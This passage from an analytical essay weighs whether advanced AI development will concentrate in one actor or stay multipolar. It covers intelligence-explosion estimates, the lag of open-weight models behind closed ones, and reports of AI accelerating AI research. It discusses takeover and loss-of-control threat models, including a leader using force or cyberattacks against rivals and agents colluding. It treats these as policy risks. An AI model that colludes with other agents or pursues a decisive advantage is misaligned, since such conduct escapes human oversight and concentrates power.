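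Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) similarly argues that competition acts as a check, because competing projects have to offer useful products to survive. A single national project would do so only as a matter of policy, which its leaders could reverse. This seems to be the best reason to doubt that one controller would maintain enough variety for long. But it concerns what controllers are likely to do, and some might maintain that variety anyway.

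### Would an actor with less variety fall behind?

Even if rivals are more inventive, a leader may be able to use what they invent. Suppose a leading company makes 60 useful discoveries a year, ten smaller rivals make 10 each, and no two discoveries are the same. The table shows how many discoveries each company can use.

| Who shares | Leader | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone publishes | 160 | 160 |
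| Rivals publish, leader keeps secrets | 160 | 100 |
| Rivals share only with one another | 60 | 100 |
| Nobody shares | 60 | 10 |

The leader falls behind only if its rivals share discoveries with one another but not with the leader. If they publish openly, their diversity helps the leader as much as it helps them. In practice, using a discovery takes skill and time, so a company can't copy everything. But ideas can spread quickly between rivals, as they did in the weeks before Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

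More computing power can also make up for less variety. Adding agents brings diminishing returns, but a company with far more chips can tolerate many wasted attempts. It can also train larger models than its smaller rivals can, however varied their ideas are.

A leader might also use force. Bostrom describes an actor that gains a decisive lead through a technological breakthrough and then prevents others from catching up, especially in technologies that matter for its security. It could then stay in power even if it discovered much less than a world of many actors would.

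Timing could also favor a focused actor. In simulations of research, closely connected groups led at first but fell behind later. If takeoff lasts only months, an actor that improves quickly might likewise win before its lack of variety becomes a problem. The argument for many actors is therefore stronger if takeoff is slow and rivals can protect themselves and their ideas.

### How one actor could pull ahead

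The usual case for concentration begins with the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. He said this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky begins *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's argument and treats it as a problem about the returns from investing intelligence in making more intelligence.

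In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that small improvements to a mind can have enormous effects. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but only humans have built cities and gone to the moon. He also doubted that AI systems with different designs could trade parts of their minds as firms trade goods. One project might therefore produce most of what it needed on its own and quickly outgrow everyone else.

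Events since 2008 partly support both sides. As Hanson might have expected, language models learned from the writing of millions of people, and several companies have built models of broadly similar ability. But the progress came largely from general methods and a great deal of computing power, and much less from companies trading specialized components, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. Neither observation settles what would happen once AI did most AI research.

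Davidson and colleagues break an intelligence explosion into three parts. AI could improve its own software, including algorithms and training data. It could also design better chips or, with robots, build more chips and chip factories. They estimate the chance that progress would keep accelerating once AI had taken over this work, assuming no interference from regulation, war or other human obstacles.

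| Type of explosion | What AI improves | Chance of acceleration | Who would have power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | software | about 50% | owners of the most AI chips and best algorithms, possibly a single company |
| AI-technology | software and chip design | about 75% | the same owners, with some power for chip makers and their suppliers |
| Full-stack | software, chip design and chip production | about 90% | companies and countries across much of industry |

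The software explosion is the least likely of the three to accelerate but would concentrate power the most. It would also probably come first, because software has the shortest delays. A company can train a new model in months, but building a chip factory takes years.

Whether software progress accelerates depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. Davidson and colleagues give a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Suppose research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency and the first doubling takes six months. At 1.2, each later doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, so ten doublings take about 38 months instead of 60 at a steady pace. At 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the one before, and progress soon becomes very slow.

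Faster progress can make a small lead much more important. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. At that pace, a company three months ahead has about 1.8 times the effective compute of its rival. If progress became ten times as fast, the same lead would mean about 320 times as much. By their estimate, a thousandfold increase roughly corresponds to the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the rival could be almost a generation behind.

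A software explosion might also end too soon to give anyone control. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software improves about a thousandfold before progress slows. Further progress depends on chips and factories, which many companies and countries control. Other companies would then have time to catch up, and the leader would need their cooperation.

Forethought considers three reasons why AI development might inevitably become centralized, and rejects each as insufficient:

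- **Rising costs.** Expensive training favors fewer projects, but not necessarily only one. If AGI cost $100 billion to develop and brought in $250 billion, two projects could split the revenue and still make a profit.
- **A decisive strategic advantage.** A project could use AI that improves itself to become powerful enough to overcome all opposition. Governments might prevent this through outside oversight, or by making the leader sell cheap access to nearly its best models.
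- **National security.** Governments will probably want a large role, but they can use defense contracts and partnerships without merging all the projects.

One of Forethought's proposals would require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, buyers would be about a year behind. If progress became ten times as fast, they would be about five weeks behind, but the difference in ability would be the same. Because the rule limits that difference, it may work better during an intelligence explosion than a rule that limits the lead to a fixed number of months. It would still depend on a government strong enough to enforce it.

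### How close developers are in late 2026

The best publicly available AI models are still closed, meaning that only their developers have the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run an open-weight model, so the gap in capability between the two kinds is a rough measure of how hard it is for others to catch up.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured this gap by finding when a public closed model first reached the same score as an open-weight model on a broad set of tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made a similar comparison for cybersecurity, using data from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the delay from how long a task each kind of model can complete.

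| Ability | Open-weight models | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Broad tests | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| Broad tests | Amazon Ergo, the best from the US | 177 days |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Length of tasks completed | general trend | about 4.4 months |

These gaps are short and don't suggest that one company has a permanent lead, but they don't show the gap steadily closing either. Raschka found that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, compared with 95 days for the much newer Kimi K3. Mozilla notes that the gap changes with every round of releases.

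A few months can still matter. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. The gap in cybersecurity is larger, which is important because a leader could use cyberattacks to slow its rivals.

The figures probably also understate how far ahead the leaders are, because Raschka compared only public models, and companies may reach the same scores earlier with private ones. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents ran on a model it hadn't released. Having the same weights also doesn't give others the money or chips to run 10,000 agents.

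Open weights help spread power, but they don't necessarily make discovery more diverse, because companies that download the same model may all miss the same things. Companies can also modify the model and train it on their own data, so the diversity depends on how they change it.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The leaders' current advantage could grow quickly if AI is already accelerating their research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports the company's estimate that agents do three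 days' work for every day its human researchers work.

OpenAI also says overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its measures of coding and experiments, because research has other bottlenecks. People still choose the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a model. If agents tripled the speed of half the research process and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would be only 1.5 times as fast.

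The agents' abilities are also uneven. In a follow-up that OpenAI published in November, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and succeeded at 79% of those that involved checking training runs (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). But they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

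Google DeepMind gave a less dramatic account in October. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The following month, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had said AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in recent gains.

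These accounts conflict less than they seem, because OpenAI mostly measured tasks and activity, while Google DeepMind's October report was about overall progress. Agents can do far more work without making models improve much faster, particularly if experiments have to wait for chips. Kavukcuoglu's remark is harder to reconcile with the October report, but AI could contribute a lot to recent gains even if the overall rate of progress hasn't changed.

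Neither company's account is good evidence that one developer is about to leave the rest behind. We would need to see that developer's overall progress accelerate while its rivals' didn't. The bottlenecks OpenAI describes may also explain why diversity matters less now than it might later. While people choose the research directions, a company can draw on the variety of its staff. If AI takes over those choices too, all of a company's directions may come from one model.

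### Why many actors aren't necessarily safer

A multipolar world avoids the danger of a single actor with unchecked power, but has its own dangers. Bostrom argues that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve, such as avoiding arms races, which are costly even without a war. Forethought adds that competing AI projects may neglect safety to stay ahead and may be unwilling to pause when their systems become dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues warn that groups of agents may collude, and that it can be hard to decide who is responsible when many agents cause harm together.

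If each of ten AI projects has an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, there is a 40% chance that at least one does. If the other projects can contain nine out of ten such failures, the chance of an uncontained failure falls to about 5%, the same as for a single project that nobody else could contain. Whether more actors make the world safer therefore depends on how well they can contain one another's failures. Racing could raise the 5% by making each project less careful, but competition can also encourage companies to expose flaws in one another's systems.

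Concentrating power in one actor has different risks. If a state goes bad, other states may overtake it or take in its refugees, and their success may inspire reform. Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would have no outside world to provide these protections, and that surveillance might make it permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as one of the great challenges of an intelligence explosion, separate from takeover by AI. Evans and colleagues write that "power must check power", and they want public and private institutions to use AI systems that check one another.

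Forethought's best guess is that merging all Western AGI projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It is very uncertain, and thinks a well-designed arrangement matters more than the number of projects. For example, a single project could be limited to training models and testing their safety, and be required to share models nearly as good as its best with companies that adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several projects could compete but need permission from a central body before training a much more powerful model.
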